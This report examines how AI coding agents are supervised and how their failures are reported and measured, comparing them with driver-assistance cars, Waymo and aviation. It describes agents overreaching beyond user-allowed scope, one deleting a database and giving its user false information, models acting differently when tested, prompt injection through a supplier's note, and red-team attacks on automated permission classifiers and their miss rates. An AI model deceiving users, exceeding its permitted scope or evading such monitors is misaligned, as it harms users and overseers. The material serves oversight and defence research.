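Public databases try to collect failures across companies. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and relies largely on published reports, while the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Both help people find cases without searching for each one, and they preserve cases after the original posts disappear. But both depend largely on what journalists choose to cover. If ten agents each delete a database, journalists may report the first case but probably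 not the tenth, even though the tenth is better evidence of a persistent fault.

### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have begun to require reports about AI, but mainly about events much worse than the loss of a database. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The table compares these laws with the order for Level 2 cars.

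| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Level 2 cars | Carmaker | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user hit | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Injury or death after tampering with or theft of the model, or loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
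| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days, less for deaths and the most serious disruptions |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer of the model | Serious incidents, which cover similar kinds of harm | Without undue delay |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If an agent destroyed data worth $50,000 at each of 20,000 shops, the losses would total $1 billion but would not reach the threshold unless they all came from one incident.

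The part of SB 53 closest to everyday misbehavior covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Replit's agent gave false information to its user, which this provision does not cover.

Lemkin's case would almost certainly fall below all these thresholds today. Nobody was hurt, and he recovered the data. SB 53 would not normally apply to Replit, which built its product on other companies' models, and building a business application is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. A much larger loss might count as serious harm to property under the Act, but only if the agent or its underlying model fell under one of the two reporting duties.

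An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may cover more of these failures, because the accidental destruction of personal data can count as a breach. An online shop whose agent erased its customer database would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. But this duty doesn't require the shop to tell the agent's maker, so the authority could receive many such notices without the company that can fix the agent learning of the failures.

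High thresholds have two reasonable aims: to keep signs of catastrophe from getting lost among thousands of reports of deleted files, and to limit how much companies must pay people to write reports. NHTSA estimates that a Level 2 crash report takes two hours of staff time. At that rate, 10,000 reports about agents would take 20,000 hours, slightly more than the agency expects the industry to spend on its whole order each year. NHTSA also argues that minor collisions rarely give it anything to act on.

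That argument is weaker for software, because severity depends heavily on what the agent can access. The same mistaken command can erase a scratch folder on one computer and a hospital's records on another. A minor incident may therefore reveal the cause of a serious one before it happens. Companies could also count minor incidents automatically instead of having an engineer and a lawyer write up each case.

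Even when a developer reports an incident under SB 53, the public learns little about it. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish anonymized summaries each year, starting in January 2027.

### Why near misses vanish

If a Level 2 car heads for a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the order requires no report. NHTSA declined in May 2026 to add near misses, saying they would increase the reporting burden. According to the senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars said they had seen cars using FSD nearly hit children. Tesla therefore had the recordings, but the order did not require it to report such events.

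Leaving out near misses also hides how well people supervise. If an order requires reports only of serious crashes, the data include some of the dangerous actions that drivers failed to stop and none that they stopped, so nobody can use the data to calculate the share of dangerous actions that drivers stop.

When an AI agent nearly causes harm, there is often a record of the near miss but no explanation of why someone stopped the agent. If a programmer refuses a command that would erase her customer database, the software might log the same thing as when she refuses a harmless command because she prefers another method. Unless someone examines the command or asks her why she refused it, reviewers can't tell the most valuable refusals from the rest.

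Silent errors are harder still, because nobody knows there is anything to report. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who left a hidden defect in the code were confident that it met all the requirements. A legal duty to report known failures would have produced no reports from them. Somebody would have to look for these errors by testing the finished work or searching the agent's records, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity evaluations.

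### What aviation does differently

The airline industry learned the value of sharing reports of near misses after a fatal crash. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

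The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report such events in confidence. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its staff read each report, remove details that identify people and airlines, and alert people who can correct urgent hazards. They also publish many reports in a searchable database and a monthly bulletin.

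Pilots have an incentive to report. The FAA may not use their reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out another way. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Airlines must still report accidents by law, so confidentiality doesn't let them hide a crash.

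NASA publishes accounts of incidents without identifying the airline, so every other airline can learn from them. Tesla's crash reports, which NHTSA publishes under the company's name, often lack an account of what happened, so other carmakers learn little about why the car crashed.

Confidential reporting has drawbacks too. Passengers can't use it to find out which airline has the most near misses. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. Pilots, like users of AI agents, can also report only what they notice.

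Copying the system for agents would also require a different incentive. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report because it helps protect their licenses. A programmer who stops her agent from deleting a database has no license to lose and gains nothing by reporting it. The companies have more to lose, since injured people could use a log of near misses in court, as the Florida plaintiffs used Tesla's record of strikeouts. Protecting individuals, as aviation does, would not remove that risk, and a law that also protected companies might deprive injured people of the records they need to make their case.

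## How much safety can a record of supervised use prove?

Even a complete list of failures is hard to interpret without the exposure, which is the amount of use (miles, sessions or actions) in which the failures happened. Ten deleted databases would be alarming in 100 sessions but not in 100 million. Together, the number of failures and the exposure give a failure rate and an often wide range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the record. For a supervised agent, these rates describe the agent and its user together rather than the agent alone.

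### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has completed n sessions without a failure. If every session has the same chance p of failing, and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually treat 5 percent as the limit of what is plausible, so they look for the p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

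Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

After 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but a company whose customers run a million sessions a day could not rule out 300 failures a day.

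The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If people notice only one failure in 20, the true rate could be 20 times the calculated bound, and the company could not rule out 6,000 failures a day.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

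The table shows how much the answer depends on how common the failure is. The last row gives the distance a developer would need for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating a real 20 percent improvement.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
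| The rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A developer can therefore learn quickly how often an agent breaks a test, but may wait years to learn how often it leaks a company's source code. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars cannot prove safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended adding simulations, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

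### When the agent keeps changing

The rule of three requires independent trials, a stable system and unchanged conditions, and AI agents meet none of these requirements well. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who describes Kalra and Paddock's argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used".

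Sessions that resemble one another are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 clean sessions come from 100 customers who each ran one routine task 100 times. An agent that has done a task correctly once will probably do it correctly again, so the record is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000. With 100 trials, the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

Updates limit how much of a safety record applies to the current system. Suppose a company releases a new model every month for a year and logs 10,000 sessions without a failure on each. If the updates made no difference to safety, the company could pool all 120,000 sessions and claim a failure rate below one in 40,000. If each update effectively created a new agent, only the latest month would count, and the company could claim only a rate below one in 3,300. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but the record can't show where,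 because an update that removes ten old faults may add a new one.

Conditions also change after the record is collected. People who come to trust an agent give it harder tasks and more access. Attackers look for situations in which it fails, so their attempts are not a random sample of past sessions. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its later behavior may also differ from the record.

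### A safe pair or a safe machine?

Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake in a share f of its actions, and the human catches a share c of those mistakes. The harm that anyone can observe is then

f × (1 − c).

The two invented agents below do equal harm under supervision but not when they work alone.

| Per million actions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mistakes by the agent | 1,000 | 20 |
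| Share the human catches | 99% | 50% |
| Harms with the human | 10 | 10 |
| Harms without the human | 1,000 | 20 |

Removing the human multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − c), which is 100 for agent A and 2 for agent B.

A clean record depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. After 10,000 sessions without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 3,300 on the failure rate of the two together. If the supervisor catches 90 percent of the agent's failures, the agent itself could fail as often as once in 330 sessions. If she catches 99 percent, it could fail once in 33. The better the supervisor, the less a clean record proves about the agent. It can support continued use with the same kind of supervision, but it is weak evidence for ending supervision.

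The formula also leaves out harm that the human causes, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to do the right thing.

### What interventions add

If a developer also knew how many harmful mistakes humans had stopped, it could add that number to the number of harms and calculate f. Intervention logs don't give this number, because they mix necessary interventions with needless ones and the total depends on how alert the supervisor was. In this invented example, interventions fall by half for two opposite reasons.

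| Per million actions | Last year | This year, with a better agent | This year, with a less attentive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mistakes by the agent | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Share the human catches | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Justified interventions | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harms | 100 | 50 | 150 |

A company that saw only the interventions might take a drop in them as good news whether or not harms also fell. If both fell, the agent has probably improved, provided that the tasks stayed the same and people still noticed the harms.

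Waymo, a driverless taxi company, found a way to separate necessary interventions from needless ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel and 65,000 miles without them. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done over the next few seconds. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

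The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, and the simulations added 29 that operators had probably prevented. Counting only actual contacts would have missed more than 60 percent of the total, including five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag deployed or would have. But more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so a raw count of takeovers would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

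Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, because the results depend on how quickly the simulated drivers react. A developer of coding agents could do something similar by running each refused command in a copy of the user's project. This would show which refusals prevented damage, but it would miss dangerous commands that users approved without noticing the harm.

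### Estimating the failures nobody caught

Two separate checks on the same actions can give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Anthropic's test of 1,053 testers, who each saw one dangerous command, makes it possible to try the method where the true total is known. The testers caught 143 commands, the classifier caught 937, and 137 appear in both counts. Suppose nobody knew the total. The testers caught 137 of the classifier's 937, or 14.6 percent. If they were equally good at catching the rest, their 143 catches would be 14.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, which gives

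143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978.

This estimate is only 7 percent below the true total of 1,053, but it is much less accurate for the commands that both checks missed. At least one check caught 943 commands, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, when the real number was 110.

The estimate is too low because the testers and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. If their catches had been independent, they would have shared about 127, and the formula would have given the right total. The ten extra shared catches lowered the estimate by 75.

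If some failures are harder than others for both checks to catch, the estimate is best read as a minimum. The estimate is too high when the checks specialize in different failures, because they catch few of the same ones. Failures that neither check can recognize, like the plausible shortcut in the fruit fly laboratory, don't affect any of the three counts.

Ordinary use does not automatically produce the data for this method. In auto mode, the user never sees the commands that the classifier blocks, so cannot judge them. A developer would need to have the user and the classifier check the same actions separately, for example by recording the classifier's output without acting on it while the user answers the prompts. Someone would also have to confirm that each flagged action was actually dangerous, since false alarms would inflate the estimate.

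### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's record of supervised driving is so large that chance is no longer the main source of doubt about it. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, the company counted 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on in the US and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. With 830 collisions, the margin of error on that rate is only about 7 percent. The dispute is about which crashes Tesla counts and what it compares them with.

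Tesla's leaders have described FSD as ten times safer than a human driver, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". In June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims in a letter from Senator Markey's office. Drawing on the Reuters investigation, they made four objections:

- Unlike crashes: Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones. Federal data on airbag crashes were available.
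- Older cars: Tesla compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and often lacks modern safety features.
- A short window: Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30.
- Lost transmissions: a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

Tesla had explained its choice of federal data before the senators wrote. It considers the data on towed vehicles the closest match to its major collisions because they include crashes of that severity whether or not anyone was hurt. It also considered a police-report database, in which about 72 percent of crashes caused only property damage, and a database of fatal crashes. This explanation supports using the towing data over those two databases, but it doesn't address the point about airbag crashes.

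Tesla's method also counts every vehicle in such a crash, including any that drove away, which makes the average driver look worse. But police never hear about many crashes, which makes the average driver look better. Tesla accepts that its US average may be too high or too low. It argues that the best comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and those under manual control.

FSD's advantage is much smaller when it is compared with manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking. In Tesla's November 2025 figures for highways, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, almost six times the US average of 1.5 million. The manually driven Teslas went about 5 million miles, which reduces the apparent benefit of FSD to a factor of 1.8, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) pointed out in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

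Tesla later published a more detailed comparison to support its application for approval in Europe. The table uses North American data for January to October 2025 from Tesla's *Article 39*. A major collision is one in which an airbag or a similar device fired.

| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Miles with FSD (millions) | Collisions per million miles with FSD | Collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
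|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main through roads | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Busy urban roads | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local streets | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Both groups are Teslas with modern safety features, and Tesla defines a collision the same way for both, so this table largely avoids the problems of mismatched crash definitions and older cars. But the FSD group contains only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group appears to include older models. Lost transmissions also matter less, because a severe crash can destroy the transmitting equipment in a manually driven Tesla too. They would make FSD look safer only if they were more common when it was on.

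The five-second window remains a serious problem, although Tesla argues that it gives drivers time to recognize a hazard and take control. If FSD steers a car into danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual. This improves FSD's record and worsens the manual record it is compared with. On highways, moving about 104 crashes from the manual group to the FSD group would erase the difference between them.

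A 30-second window would have the opposite fault, since it would attribute to FSD some crashes that drivers caused after switching it off. Publishing results for both windows would show how much the choice matters.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which leaves some of the hardest miles to the human, and that people who pay for FSD may already be safer drivers.

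Koopman thought nobody could conclude anything useful about FSD's safety from Tesla's earlier report. The later figures are better evidence and are consistent with a real benefit, but they don't show how much of the difference FSD caused.

Even if the safety benefit is real, it comes from the driver and the car together. Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary. Its tests on fixed routes in six European cities show how much drivers can contribute. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests, each covering one encounter with something like a crosswalk or a traffic light. But its trained drivers had to take over in about 1 percent of the tests to keep the car safe or stop it from breaking a traffic law. At stop signs, they took over in 7 percent of tests.

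Tesla also reports that FSD caused no collisions in about one million miles of European testing. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as three per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features have about 0.3 major collisions per million miles in Europe, so a person driving one would probably also have had none over that distance.

### Waymo's miles without a driver

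Without a driver, c drops out of the formula, so the remaining crashes measure the machine much more directly. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. It publishes that mileage by city alongside its crash rates.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
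| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo bases the benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault and identifies each one by its federal report number, so other researchers can check the results.

The injury benchmark adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82.

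The objection that it is unfair to compare new cars with old ones also applies to Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that addressed this objection using data from 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's vehicles had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent fewer than the latest generation alone. Waymo took part in the study, so it is not independent.

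*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly checks Waymo's studies without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, as those studies found, these crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than of human drivers' total. The paper finds that the two approaches agree, but its method cannot show whether the total number of crashes is lower.

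Critics still dispute how much Waymo's record proves. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash rates omit other kinds of harm. For example, the senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymos blocked emergency workers during a shooting. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and the results do not apply to freeways or snow. People also remain involved, because the cars can request help from remote staff in unusual situations.

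Waymo's record provides the weakest evidence about deaths. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough to judge its death rate only if nobody had died, the software had stayed the same and the national death rate were a fair benchmark for city streets. Waymo combines results from many software versions. It does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

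Crash rates can also differ between driverless and supervised miles. The eight airbag crashes in the 2020 study, five of them simulated, amounted to about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since averaged 0.30 per million. The software may have improved, the simulations may have been too pessimistic, or the cars may now drive on different roads.

The direct evidence came only after Waymo had exposed the public to cars without a driver. Waymo started small, and by early 2020 only 5 to 10 percent of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in Phoenix had nobody at the wheel.

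Developers of AI agents could build a similar record from existing use, such as the quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions that begin with permission checks switched off. Some of these users still watch and interrupt the agent, but the number of serious harms per million actions in their sessions would be closer to the agent's own failure rate than the same measure from sessions with permission checks. Anthropic would have to account for whether these users choose safer tasks or keep better backups. It would also need a human benchmark, such as how often programmers working without an agent delete the wrong database.

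## Which changes make supervision catch more?

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask the user to approve fewer, larger decisions. In plan mode, the user accepts, edits or rejects a whole plan before the agent changes any files. For example, a programmer who wants the agent to add refunds to the online shop reads one plan instead of answering dozens of prompts about individual files and commands.

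Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Users who approved by reflex would reject few of either, so the gap suggests that many users read the plans. Anthropic has not reported how many rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users accepted, so the gap doesn't show whether users judge plans well.

People can also start approving plans out of habit. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the code later. One skipped a section that, if read, would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. *Waypoint* also cites HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a plan before coding starts. Its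 users approved 82 percent of plans.

Felder and colleagues then built a tool that splits a plan into editable parts and shows the agent's assumptions, so that a developer can challenge one assumption without discussing the whole plan. Sixteen developers tried both this tool and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the tool, more of their objections concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control but took longer. The study did not measure what share of faulty plans they caught. Feeling in control is weak evidence that they caught more, since most people who missed hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were also confident.

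Plan approval is better at catching a wrong approach than a wrong command, because even a sound plan leaves much undecided. An agent may carry out a sensible step, such as "Remove old test orders", with a command that also removes real orders. Agents may also not follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans.

If an agent asks questions during its work, the user can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking users for confirmation at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. Saving time is not the same as preventing harm, but it gives users a reason to keep these checks on.

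### Showing what an action will do

An approval prompt can also give the supervisor better information, such as a file's history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

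Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 77% | 39 seconds |
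| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 82% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen showed the same facts as the log. Its catch rate was about 8 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, there was no improvement, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

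The best screen took 17 seconds longer per prompt than the plainest one, or about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. That delay may be reasonable for a few consequential actions but not for every command. People would probably catch less in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

Simply showing more of the agent's work is less promising. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues skipped the agent's written reasoning because it took too much time or attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, one design helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

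### Letting software answer the prompts

Claude Code's auto mode removes most prompts by having software answer them. Anthropic's engineers describe three stages:

1. Fixed rules let routine actions through. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review and reverse the changes.
2. A classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If that pass flags an action, a second pass reasons about it before deciding.
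3. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the decisions to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a command by explaining it, and malicious text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. If the agent asks to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

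In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The first pass alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. Adding the second pass removed about 810 needless blocks and let through roughly five more of the 52 overreaching actions. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because users switch off a supervisor that constantly interrupts them.

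The 52 cases came from supervised use by Anthropic's own staff, where an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards. This is a clear case of a developer learning from deployment, because refusals became a test of the classifier that now replaces many of them. But the collection includes only overreach that was noticed, so it can't show how the classifier handles mistakes that both employees and monitoring software miss.

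Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the original had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. An outsider thus verified the fix, which is the last step in the chain from a failure to a safer agent.

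Another outside test provides little evidence about the classifier, because Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks with hidden instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks switched off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using Codex's automated reviewer, 5.8 percent succeeded. OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

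OpenAI's system, Auto-review, relies more heavily on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The working agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same whoever reviews the actions.

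Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overreaching actions. This result is not comparable with Anthropic's 83 percent on real cases because the two companies used different tests. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Limits that the user never stated

An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request did not mention this limit. Across the three products, the automated reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the answer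 key allowed.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which part of the software the agent could touch. They resubmitted the same recorded actions with and without that sentence.

| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
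|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The reviewers therefore mostly had no stated rule to check against, and stronger models were not reliably more accurate. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for Claude Code's reviews, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model refused to answer in every detailed review, which the software counts as a block, and false blocks on another set of tasks rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

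The sentence also helped the agents themselves. When all three repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. That is a large benefit for one added sentence, but real users would benefit less. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, whereas a user has to think of them herself and may leave one out. The benchmark was also deliberately ambiguous, and the Claude Code figures rest on only 24 forbidden actions, of which its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 in three rounds of judging.

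These results help explain why auto mode's scores differ so much. It stopped 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people, 83 percent of real overreach by staff members' agents, and between a third and three-fifths of the forbidden actions here. An automated reviewer does well when the command itself shows the danger, but badly when the action is dangerous only because it goes against a wish the user never stated.

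### A supervisor chosen by the vendor

Critics object that automated review moves oversight from the user to a machine run by the company that sells the agent. Michael and Roesner found that commercial products often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or user control. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, had to test it inside the product. The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots. In Yang and colleagues' test of Claude Code, one Claude model did the work and another checked it.

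Defenders reply that a measured catch rate is better than an assumed one. A company can test a classifier on thousands of planted commands after every update, which it can't do with each of its customers. In one measurement, people caught 13.6 percent of the planted commands. The classifier is also less opaque than the objection implies. Users can list auto mode's default rules and edit what it trusts, blocks and allows, and OpenAI has published its reviewer's code. But neither the rules nor the code shows why the underlying model approved a particular action.

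In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people remain indispensable because some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. As evidence from practice, they report that in April 2026 all 21 commercial systems they examined kept a person involved in security decisions. That evidence is now weaker because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's auto mode has become the starting mode on every plan, though it still falls back on the user after repeated blocks.

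The argument about private knowledge is stronger, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues supports it. But the user supplied that knowledge most effectively in the original request. So a person can be indispensable for setting the limits but not be the best choice for checking every command against them.

### Limits that need no attention

Some protections work even if nobody is watching. The simplest is to withhold access. An agent without the password for the live customer database can't erase it, even if the programmer approves its requests carelessly.

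*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how several such limits affect both attacks and legitimate work. It tested six coding agents, all using the same AI model, on 23 tasks containing planted attacks. Cutting off the network reduced successful attacks from 57.1 to 0.8 percent, but lowered the agents' score on the legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only setting reduced successful attacks from 8.3 to 0.8 percent and lowered the score by 34 points. Lists of allowed commands lowered the score much less, and lists of forbidden commands were associated with slightly more completed work.

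Lists leave gaps, however. An agent barred from using the standard deletion command might delete the same files with a short Python script. Zhu and colleagues also found that, of the protections they could confirm across 40 coding products, about half were off by default. Users tend to loosen limits over time. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that nothing in current products systematically narrows it again.

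Being able to undo an agent's actions limits the damage from a mistake that everyone missed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system they built that tries each command before accepting its effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. An AI reviewer compares this record with the user's request. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the saved copy.

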